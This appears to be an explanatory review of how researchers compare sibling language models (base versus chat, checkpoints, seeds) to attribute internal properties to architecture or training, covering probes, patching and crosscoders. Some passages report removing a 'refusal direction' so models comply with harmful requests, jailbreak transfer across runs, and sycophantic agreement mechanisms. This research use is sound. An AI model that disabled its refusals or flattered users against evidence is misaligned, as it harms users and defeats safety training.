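# Architecture or training recipe: comparing related models to find where a model property comes from

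## What a comparison between related models can and cannot attribute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers who look inside these networks often find that one model has an internal property, meaning a feature of its workings rather than its output, that another lacks. For example, a simple classifier can detect from one model's internal activity that its next prediction will be poor, while the same kind of classifier detects almost nothing in another model of similar size. Researchers then want to know where the difference comes from.

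A model's property may come from its architecture or its training recipe. The architecture is the network's fixed design, including its types of layer, its depth and width, its number of attention heads (the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another) and how it normalises its internal values. The training recipe is everything that determines the network's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that the design leaves open. To separate the two, researchers compare models that share an architecture but were trained differently, or models that were trained the same way but differ in architecture. Models that have one thing in common usually have several, so it takes some care to say which of them a comparison has tested.

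### How a model gets its properties

Developers start with random weights in the chosen architecture, so its predictions are useless at first. They then pretrain the network on a very large body of text to produce a base model. After each batch of text, an optimiser, the rule for updating weights, adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The pretraining seed is a number that fixes the random starting weights, the order of the data, or both.

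In recent models, even this phase is split into stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on more specialised data, then 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to extend the length of text the model can handle.

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers post-train it to do so. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. Preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. A developer can post-train the same base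 model more than once to produce different models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three lines of models descended from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base: "Think" for explicit reasoning, "Instruct" for conversation, and "RL-Zero", which is trained with reinforcement learning without any SFT.

Models like these, with the same architecture but different training, are siblings. Most published siblings also share a pretraining run, meaning one particular pass from random weights to a base model. The same recipe and seed can still produce different runs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) retrained a small Pythia model twice with its original starting weights and data order, but on 8 processors instead of the original 32. This changes the order in which the processors add up their corrections to the weights, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can accumulate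 over 143,000 steps. One of the two reruns, which used newer software, ended up well off the trend of related models on the property under study.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) gave an early, clear statement of the distinction between a model artifact and the procedure that produced it. An experiment on a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) supports conclusions about that artifact but may not support conclusions about the procedure, which includes the architecture, the training data, how the starting weights are chosen and the training objective. The claim that an architecture causes a property is about procedures, but researchers nearly always test it on a handful of artifacts.

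### What researchers measure

A model's weights are fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes between input and prediction, change with every text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the activations of most interest are those in the residual stream. The residual stream is a long list of numbers at each token position. Each layer takes its input from this list and adds its output back to it.

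A probe is a simple classifier, or a single direction, that reads information from a model's activations. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict how large a model's error on the next token would be. Each probe's score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual errors, after controlling for the model's output confidence and the overall size of its activations. A score near zero means the probe adds almost no information beyond those two measures.

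Probes only read a model's activations, while steering vectors and activation patching change them. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does. Activation patching replaces activations in one pass through the network with activations from another, to see what they cause. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used activation patching to locate stereotypes. They first ran a model normally on sentence pairs, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. They ran it again with noise over the word "Italy", which weakened the preference for the stereotype. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activation at one layer and one token. That activation scores 1 if restoring it brings the preference back in full and 0 if it brings none of it back.

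All these techniques require choosing a layer. Researchers often choose it with a layer sweep, in which they repeat the measurement at every layer, sometimes at several steering strengths, and report either the best result or the whole curve.

### Differences and agreements

A difference between two models can come only from something that differs between them, and how the researchers measured them is always a possible cause. Anything the models have in common could explain a property they share.

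Comparing models descended from the same base is useful because what they share cannot explain how they differ. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, took seven published descendants of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much the changes in each descendant's later layers depend on the changes in its earlier ones. The results ranged from −0.54 to +2.20 logits (a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities). All seven have the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the spread. Zhou notes that data, training history or both still can.

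People often forget that a difference between related models can come from how each was measured. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared a small Qwen3 base model with its chat version. The base model produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so it received plain prompts while the chat model received formatted ones. "Philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34% in the chat model's answers to introspective questions and below 9% in the base model's. Post-training may well explain the difference, but the formatting may too, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison doesn't separate them.

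*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) examines a score obtained by feeding a model's output back into it. The score ranged from 0.122 to 0.804 as two settings of the test changed, while the spread across ten models was 0.051. Two teams using different models and different settings could therefore report a large gap that had almost nothing to do with the models. Searching over layers, steering strengths and prompts can also create spurious differences.

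The second half of the rule is easier to break. Suppose two chat models built on one base both carry some readable signal. The signal survived different post-training, but it could come from the architecture, the pretraining data or the particular pretraining run, because the models share all three. The run can matter even when the data and architecture are the same. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompts that defeat a model's safety training correlate at 0.984 between two post-trained copies of one run, but at only 0.811 between separate runs with the same data and architecture.

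When two related models share a property, whatever differs between them was not needed to produce it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the mechanism by which a chat model goes along with a wrong answer also appears in its base model, under matched phrasing. The paper concludes that post-training did not install the mechanism from scratch. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it does not show whether the mechanism came from the architecture, the data or the particular training run. A shared mechanism can also differ in strength. The ten attention heads with the strongest early effects in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 there, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

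The table applies the rule to the pairs of models that researchers compare most often. Every entry under "difference" assumes they measured both models the same way.

| Pair | What stays fixed | What a difference shows | What an agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two post-trainings of one base | Architecture and pretraining run | Something in post-training matters | The property does not hinge on what separates the two post-trainings; architecture, pretraining data and the run all remain possible sources |
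| Successive stages of one model | Architecture and all training up to the earlier stage | The later stage changed the property | The later stage neither created nor removed it |
| Two pretraining seeds, same data | Architecture and the recipe apart from the seed | Chance matters: starting weights, data order or numerical drift | The property recurs across runs; architecture and recipe both remain possible sources |
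| Same architecture, different data | Architecture, objective, optimiser and schedule | Data matters, if the gap exceeds the gap between seeds | The property survives this change of data; it may still come from what the two datasets have in common |
| Different architectures, one recipe | Data, objective, optimiser and schedule, as far as model size allows | Architecture matters under this recipe, if the gap exceeds the gap between seeds | This change of design does not matter under this recipe |
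| Trained and untrained copies | Architecture and starting weights | Training produced or altered the property | Architecture with random weights is enough, or the measurement is picking up the input text |

In one study, Yahia and colleagues made most of the comparisons in the table. They followed OLMo 2 models through successive stages, compared ten seeds of a Pythia model, compared 25 models that differ in pretraining data, and examined untrained copies. In a trained model, the preference for a stereotype correlates with how often the relevant words occur together in the training text. The correlation is absent at step 0 and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. The comparison with untrained copies, in the last row of the table, therefore shows that the architecture alone does not produce the correlation.

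Published models do not always match the "what stays fixed" column. OLMo 2's developers did not train the Instruct model from the checkpoint they released as the base, so Yahia and colleagues used the last midtraining checkpoint for that comparison. Someone who downloaded the files labelled "base" and "Instruct" would have had a slightly different pair than the labels suggest.

The choice of row also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that averaging over seeds treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. That is right for a claim about architecture, but someone about to deploy a particular model may care mainly about the peculiarities of its training run.

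### Why "architecture or recipe" can be a false choice

The effect of a recipe may depend on the architecture it is applied to, but the rule so far covers only one source at a time. The following example is invented, with scores that could come from a probe like Carmichael's.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Architecture B | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Four researchers who each see only one row or one column can reach different conclusions. The first tests architecture A under both recipes, sees the score fall by 0.20, and attributes the fall to the recipe. The second tests architecture B, sees a fall of 0.02, and concludes that the recipe hardly matters. The third compares A with B under recipe 1, finds no difference, and concludes that architecture has no effect. The fourth makes the same comparison under recipe 2, finds a gap of 0.18, and attributes it to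 architecture. All four measured correctly, and each conclusion is correct for the row or column it came from.

The number that reconciles them is the interaction: the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

(0.30 − 0.10) − (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18

Working by columns instead gives the same answer, since (0.30 − 0.30) − (0.10 − 0.28) is also 0.18. Because the arithmetic is symmetrical, there is no fact about how much of the 0.18 belongs to the architecture. The low score requires both architecture A and recipe 2, and changing either one restores most of the signal.

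Estimating an interaction takes four models, and each adds noise. If scores vary between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of *s*, independently in each cell, the interaction has a standard deviation of 2*s*. In the invented example, a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05 would put the interaction of 0.18 within two standard deviations of zero.

Carmichael's real results look much like the invented ones. The Pythia models share a dataset and a general recipe, but the 1-billion-parameter model scores 0.246 and the 1.4-billion-parameter model scores 0.106, which points to architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B come from different developers and have the same width and the same numbers of layers and attention heads, but they score 0.313 and 0.093, which points to the recipe. Carmichael accepts both conclusions. Within a recipe, whether the signal survives depends on the configuration,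 and changing the recipe changes which configurations lose it. This is a claim about an interaction between architecture and recipe, though the paper's title may suggest otherwise.

This is not yet a measured interaction, though, because nobody has trained the two Pythia designs under Mistral's or Llama's recipe, so the four models do not form a two-by-two comparison. Carmichael classes the comparison across developers as observational. Even the two Pythia models did not share exactly the same recipe. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the 1-billion version is the only one in its family trained in a number format called bfloat16, which its developers used after a sudden jump in the model's error under the usual format. The study excludes this model from every comparison across sizes. Nobody knows whether the format affects Carmichael's score.

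Other researchers have used proper crossed designs, where the difficulty is naming the factors. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks in models, such as a habit of favouring Italian food, and ranked the methods by how easily interpretability tools could uncover the quirk. When they switched the starting model from OLMo 2 1B to Gemma 3 1B, the ranking stayed much the same for some quirks and changed substantially for others. They attribute this interaction between training method and starting model to "model architecture", but the switch also changed the pretraining data, the pretraining run and the earlier post-training.

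Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two starting models on each of two sets of instruction data and found that human-like biases in decision-making depend more on the starting model than on the instruction data. They attribute the biases to pretraining, but their main starting models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in architecture and size as well as in data. The other team calls a very similar combination of differences "architecture", and neither study's design can separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

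Parts of a single training recipe can also interact. Yahia and colleagues report that keeping only the 10% of documents ranked highest by a quality classifier raised a model's stereotype score by 3.70 percentage points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on another, an interaction of 5.55 points. The same score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across ten seeds of a smaller model. If the larger models vary about as much, an interaction calculated from four runs has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The interaction is then a little over two standard deviations, while the drop of 1.85 could easily be chance.

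## Released base and chat versions of one model

The least expensive way to look for the source of a property is to compare the internals of released models, which requires no training. Developers often publish both a base model and a chat version that they made from it by post-training. The two have the same architecture and usually the same pretraining run, so a difference between them must come from post-training or from the measurement. Whether researchers find a difference depends heavily on which property they look at and how they look for it.

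### Four properties of the same models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models on factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, each in three versions: the base model, the developer's own "Instruct" model, and a model post-trained with SFT only. The SFT models come from separate projects that fine-tuned the same bases on the public Tülu datasets, so they are separate post-trainings and not an intermediate stage between the base and Instruct models.

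To find where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model had to label each statement TRUE or FALSE after seeing four labelled examples. The researchers ran the model repeatedly on the false statement. In each run, they replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the true statement, and recorded how far the answer moved towards TRUE. They then mapped the results by layer and token position, with high values where the activation carries the fact.

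The maps for base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets in both families. One dataset used facts from the Tülu data, so the result also holds for facts that the SFT models saw during fine-tuning. The maps for SFT models were nearly as close to the base, except on negated statements about Spanish translations, where the correlation for Mistral's SFT model was −0.08. That model gave TRUE an average probability of about 78% on false statements, so patching had little left to change. The low correlation alone could be mistaken for a large effect of fine-tuning.

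The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. In every model, patching mattered at the subject, the object and the last token. Llama and Mistral come from different developers, so the sentences themselves probably determine much of the map. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, which removes small differences. They did not report the correlation between a Llama map and a Mistral map, which would show how much of the 0.98 depends on shared ancestry.

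They also ran a stricter test by patching activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The post-trained models stored facts in the same locations and could still use the old representations, but they had also developed new ones that the base models could not use.

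To find a direction for truthfulness, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, at one layer just before the middle of the network. They used this direction as a probe and tested it each time on a dataset they had left out when computing it. On six datasets, the base model's probe classified statements from Llama Instruct's activations about as well as the Instruct model's own probe did, from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better.

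The base model's direction also worked for steering. The team added it to the Instruct model's activations to turn FALSE answers into TRUE, and subtracted it for the reverse. If *P* is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE on false statements, and *P′* is the same quantity after steering, then

effect = (*P′* − *P*) / (1 − *P*)

An effect of 1 means that steering produced all the possible change. In Llama Instruct, steering with the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90, and steering with Instruct's own direction had an effect of 0.62 to 0.88. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on each dataset. This is the best supported of the four results, because a direction from one model can be used both to read and to change the other's answers.

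The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction, again as a difference between average activations, this time from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding this direction to a model's activations should make it refuse harmless requests, and deleting the part of every activation that lies along the direction should make it comply with harmful ones. They tested 100 requests of each kind and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". They also added two model families for these tests, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The table shows the share of requests that each post-trained model refused.

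| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama Instruct and Gemma, the model's own direction controls refusal and the base model's direction has very little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has limited use in the chat model. The results for Qwen and Llama's SFT model fit that conclusion less well. Removing the base direction from Qwen cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing Qwen's own direction did, although the paper counts this as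 a failed transfer. Adding the base direction to Llama's SFT model made it refuse 85% of the time. Du and colleagues call that case abnormal and suggest that DPO later reduced the Instruct model's tendency to refuse. But Llama Instruct was not trained from this SFT model, so the two may differ for many other reasons.

Some of the contrast in Llama may also come from where the team read the activations. Base models have no official chat format, so the researchers wrote one for each. They chose the most effective token position for each model, which was the fourth from the end in the Llama base, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in Instruct. Directions from different tokens in different formats could differ even if post-training had changed nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers used the last token in both Gemma models and the base direction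 still failed.

The fourth property is confidence, the probability a model gives to the token it chooses. Base and post-trained models differ in confidence, and Du and colleagues asked whether "entropy neurons" could explain why. These last-layer neurons make all of a model's predictions more or less confident without changing their order. To find them, the team took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then picked the ten whose direct effect varies least from token to token. In five comparisons, including one of Llama 2 7B, the base and post-trained models shared eight to ten of these neurons.

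The evidence from Du and colleagues supports the claim that post-training left the entropy neurons in place. It doesn't support their inference that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, because they examined only the neurons' weights. A chat model could still activate the same neurons more strongly or more often.

### Why the verdict depends on the property

Some of the variation probably reflects what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining rewards keeping track of facts and of which statements are true, because both help a model predict ordinary text. It rarely rewards refusing a request, because a refusal is rarely the most likely continuation of a web page. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so post-training had much more to add.

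The team also held the four properties to different standards. Knowledge passed when they compared locations and when they moved activations from base to chat, but often failed when they moved activations from chat to base. For truthfulness, they published results only for directions moved from base to chat. If they had judged knowledge by that test alone, it would have looked just as well preserved as truthfulness. The claim that post-training preserves a property therefore means something slightly different for each of the four.

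Post-training itself combines several steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Rewriting or Reweighting?*, 2026) studied repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. For each behaviour, they identified a small set of units whose activity predicts it, then found the few directions that account for most of the variation in those units. They tracked these directions through training by measuring their overlap, which is 1 when two sets of directions span the same space and close to 0 when the spaces are unrelated.

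SFT moved the directions substantially. Reward training changed the behaviour but left most of the directions in place, so the model entered the same internal states more or less often, or responded to them more or less strongly. Many published chat models have had both kinds of training, so comparing them with their base models shows only the combined effect, which may resemble the effect of SFT for one property and of reward training for another.

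### How a comparison tool can create a difference

Du and colleagues chose their four properties in advance. Researchers who don't know what to look for can use a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called latents, ideally each correspond to a recognisable concept. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once.

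For an input *x*, each latent *j* has a single strength *f*ⱼ(*x*) that applies to both models. It also has two directions, *d*ⱼ(base) and *d*ⱼ(chat), one for each model. The crosscoder reconstructs the two activations as

base activation ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) · *d*ⱼ(base) + a constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) · *d*ⱼ(chat) + a constant

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse:

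loss = ½ (base error) + ½ (chat error) + μ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*) · (‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a direction, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this version an L1 crosscoder. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction has nothing to reconstruct, so the penalty should shrink that direction to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore measured how specific a latent is by comparing the two lengths:

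Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

Δ is 1 when a latent's base direction has zero length, 0 when its chat direction has zero length, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. By convention, a latent is "chat-only" if its Δ is at least 0.9.

A latent that is specific to the chat model should have a base direction of zero, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two other reasons a base direction can be zero. A base direction of zero therefore doesn't establish that a latent is specific to the chat model.

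They call the first Complete Shrinkage. It can occur when a concept contributes strongly to the chat model's activations and weakly to the base model's. A short base direction would slightly reduce the base model's reconstruction error but increase the penalty. If the penalty would increase by more than the error would fall, training shrinks the direction to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

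The second fault, Latent Decoupling, is that a concept common to both models can appear as one base-only latent and one chat-only latent. The loss does not favor a single shared latent over this split. For example, a shared latent with a strength of 3 and a direction of length 1 for each model incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, in units of μ. Two latents of strength 3, one with only the base direction and one with only the chat direction, incur 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6 and reconstruct the activations equally well.

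Minder and colleagues tested for both faults in an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained on middle-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each chat-only latent, they took its direction in the chat model and found the multiple that best fits the base model's activations and the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. To tell the faults apart, they fitted the direction separately to the reconstruction error, where shrunken concepts end up, and to the reconstruction, where decoupled concepts end up.

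They repeated the test on other pairs, including a chat model before and after medical fine-tuning and a small reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Pair | L1: latents found only in the later model | Of these, false | BatchTopK: latents found only in the later model | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
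| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The false rate was highest when the fine-tuning was narrowest. A researcher using an L1 crosscoder would have reported 59 new concepts from the extra reinforcement learning, but only one of them would have passed the check.

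The BatchTopK columns come from a crosscoder that enforces sparsity without penalising length. It keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs, 100 per input on average for the Gemma pair, and sets the rest to zero. A short base direction adds no penalty, which removes the pressure behind Complete Shrinkage. Training also now favours a shared latent over a decoupled pair, because the pair uses two of the available places instead of one.

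The improvement is real, but the tiny BatchTopK counts should be interpreted with some care. In the last two rows the crosscoder found no latents to check, so the absence of false ones is weak evidence that it avoids them. Minder and colleagues also point out that the new rule favours shared latents. It prefers a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so the crosscoder may miss some real differences. A variant without this bias produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled.

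A fairer comparison uses the same number of latents from each crosscoder. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each Gemma crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK and 13 from L1 had ratios below a strict threshold of 0.2. BatchTopK therefore finds more chat-specific concepts as well as fewer false ones.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these latents affect what the chat model does. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with those of the unaltered chat model using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a set of latents captures what makes the chat model different from the base model, adding its contributions should greatly reduce this divergence.

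For BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the response, while the other half closed 6%. For L1, the latents with the higher Δ did no better than the rest, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 latents by the team's own ratio test did work, so some of them mattered, but ranking by Δ did not identify them. Because the test covered thousands of latents at once, it supports the BatchTopK ranking better than it supports any one of the 134 latents. Many of those 134 have plausible meanings, such as requests for harmful instructions, false claims by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

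Even all the latents together closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses. The part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference than the part it captured. The method also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. In the L1 crosscoder, the team found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction, and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different text. Both models seem to represent those concepts the same way but use them in different contexts.

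### Two inferences from agreement

A measurement can exaggerate a difference between models, as crosscoders did. Researchers can also overinterpret a similarity, usually by attributing it to the architecture when it has other causes.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes on every layer of 16 models to tell whether a set of documents answers a question, lacks the answer or contains conflicting answers. They built 7,173 test cases around invented facts so that the models could not rely on memory. Four of the models were the base, SFT, DPO and Instruct versions of OLMo 2 1B, and the best probe in each was right 75%, 77%, 77% and 78% of the time, in that order. The curves of accuracy by layer had nearly the same shape in all four and peaked in a similar range. Huq and colleagues attribute the depth at which the signal is easiest to read more to the "backbone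 architecture" than to post-training.

The second half of that claim follows from the results, since post-training did not move the peak much. The first half does not, because the four checkpoints also share a pretraining run, and that run or its data could have determined the position of the peak.

Even the evidence against post-training is weaker than it looks from the four curves. The published scores for the SFT and DPO versions are identical in all nine columns of the main results, and identical to three decimal places in a control with shuffled labels. Two different models could conceivably match that closely, but it also seems possible that one model's scores were entered twice.

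In the same study, probes transferred well among the SFT, DPO and Instruct versions, but failed to transfer between these and the base model in either direction. Post-training had changed how the information was arranged without moving it to another depth, so models with similar curves can still represent the information differently. Huq and colleagues also found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct peaks unusually early, and proposed its post-training as a possible reason. That may be right, but it fits poorly with the idea that architecture sets the peak's position.

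In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared how 12 models arrange 21 emotion concepts. For each model, Jeong averaged the activations on short passages about each emotion and subtracted the overall mean, which gave one direction per emotion. The angles between these directions give 210 pairwise similarities. Two models have the same "emotion geometry" if they rank those 210 pairs in the same order, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 1.

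In five of the six families, the correlation between the base and instruct versions was between 0.918 and 0.985. Across families, correlations between instruct models ranged from 0.742 to 0.919, with the highest between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong interprets the Llama result as a family signature that persists despite a 2.7-fold difference in size.

The two Llama models have a similar design, but they also come from one developer with related data and methods. Jeong's definition of family identity includes architectural family, data lineage and training pipeline, so we can't tell from the result which of the three matters. The result also rests on a single pair of models, and their lead is modest, since unrelated families already averaged about 0.83. Such broad agreement suggests a cause common to all the models, possibly the way people write about emotions.

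In the sixth family, Gemma 3 1B, the correlation between base and instruct was only 0.190, but the base model also correlated at about 0.2 with every other model. The base model's activations point in almost the same direction whatever the text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), so small numerical errors can swamp the differences between emotions. Jeong warns against treating the low correlations as a fact about the model's emotions, yet also proposes that post-training reshapes representations that have not matured. If the base measurement is mostly noise, the 0.190 correlation can't be used to measure how much post-training changed the model.

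Changes in method can have effects just as large. When Jeong measured the same Mistral model at two levels of numerical precision, with the rest of the procedure fixed, the two results correlated at only 0.215. Two teams using different precision could therefore get results for the same model that match each other less closely than they match results for another company's model.

### What else differs between the two downloads

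Even if the measurement is sound and the difference between the base and chat models is real, post-training can include several changes that have little to do with the property under study.

The most visible difference between the base and chat versions is the chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Chat models are trained on these tokens throughout post-training, while a base model may have had almost no training on them. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens. They also ran the chat model with its middle-layer activations replaced by the base model's on every token outside the template. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's usual predictions as when they added the most chat-specific half of the latents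 to the base model's activations. Much of the difference between the two models at that layer is therefore concentrated on a few formatting tokens.

The chat template can also affect how many differences a study finds. Another team trained an earlier crosscoder on the same two Gemma models without the template and classed 1.6% of its latents as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 version. The earlier crosscoder was also much smaller, so the template may not be the only reason for the difference.

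No single prompt format is fair to both models, and giving each model its own format leaves the same ambiguity as in the Qwen3 comparison of introspective answers. Researchers can at least run both models on both formats. If the difference appears in only one format, it depends on the prompt format as well as the training, so calling it an "effect of post-training" would be misleading.

The training data is harder to examine. Du and colleagues could test the SFT models on facts from their own fine-tuning data because the Tülu datasets are public, but they could not do this for Meta's Instruct model. Without the data, nobody can tell whether a change came from safety examples, general conversation, mathematics or something else. The seven descendants of Llama 3.1 8B that Zhou compared show how much post-training of the same base can vary. Post-training can also start from a checkpoint other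 than the base model. Huq and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct started its training from an SFT checkpoint of their reasoning model, so a comparison with the base would include the effects of some training for reasoning. Model families that publish every stage avoid much of this problem, which is why researchers have used OLMo checkpoints to study when introspective abilities appear.

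Chat versions differ in how far their weights have moved from the base model's. In one study of Google's models, the change was about twelve times smaller for the Gemma 2 pair than for the Gemma 1 pair. The size of the change matters most when the base and chat versions share a property. If post-training barely altered the weights, most properties would probably survive it, so their survival is weak evidence that they are robust. Anyone who downloads both versions can calculate the size of the change, but Du and colleagues do not report it for their pairs. The size is only a rough guide to what changed inside the model, since Gemma 2 9B was one of the models in which the base model's refusal direction failed.

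## One model followed from random weights to its final training stage

Some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, and a few also publish checkpoints from pretraining, starting from the random initial weights. Researchers can then repeat the same measurement on each of a model's checkpoints to see at which stage a property changed.

If a property appears between two checkpoints, the training stage between them must have at least partly caused it. The comparison shows when the property appeared but not which part of the stage was responsible, because a new stage usually changes the data, objective and prompt format at once. A behavior that first appears in the last week of training may also depend on the months of training before it.

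Several groups have used such checkpoints, all from the same family of OLMo models, to study whether a model can report that someone has altered its activations. Their conclusions look incompatible. One group traces the ability to preference training, another finds it in the base model, and part of what the ability requires is present even in untrained networks.

### Variants of the same Claude models

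*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when a researcher adds a concept to their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey then told the model that the researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a word's vector to the residual stream while the model answered, and in others added nothing.

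A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer that reported an injected thought and then named the right concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway, and it could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models, which Anthropic offers to customers, never reported one. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose usual answer is no, and the injections did not make it say yes more often.

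Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants. Each shares its pretrained base with a production model, but Anthropic post-trained it to avoid refusing requests. Some of these variants often reported injections that had not happened. Others, including the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, had significantly more true reports than false ones. Pretraining can't explain the difference between a variant and its production model, because they share the same base. The base models Lindsey tested had fairly high rates of false reports, and none had a higher rate of true reports than false ones.

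Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to "eliciting" the ability, which leaves open whether post-training creates it or brings out something already there. The study also can't explain why Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other production models, because, as Lindsey acknowledges, the models differ in many ways and the gaps may come from pretraining, post-training or both. Outside researchers can't inject anything into Claude's activations, so they studied open models instead.

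### Finding the stage in open models

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, ran a similar test on open models. They made the concept vectors in nearly the same way, multiplied each by a strength α, and added the result at one layer. They told the model that half of the trials would contain an injection and asked whether it detected one. A second language model judged whether each answer reported an injection.

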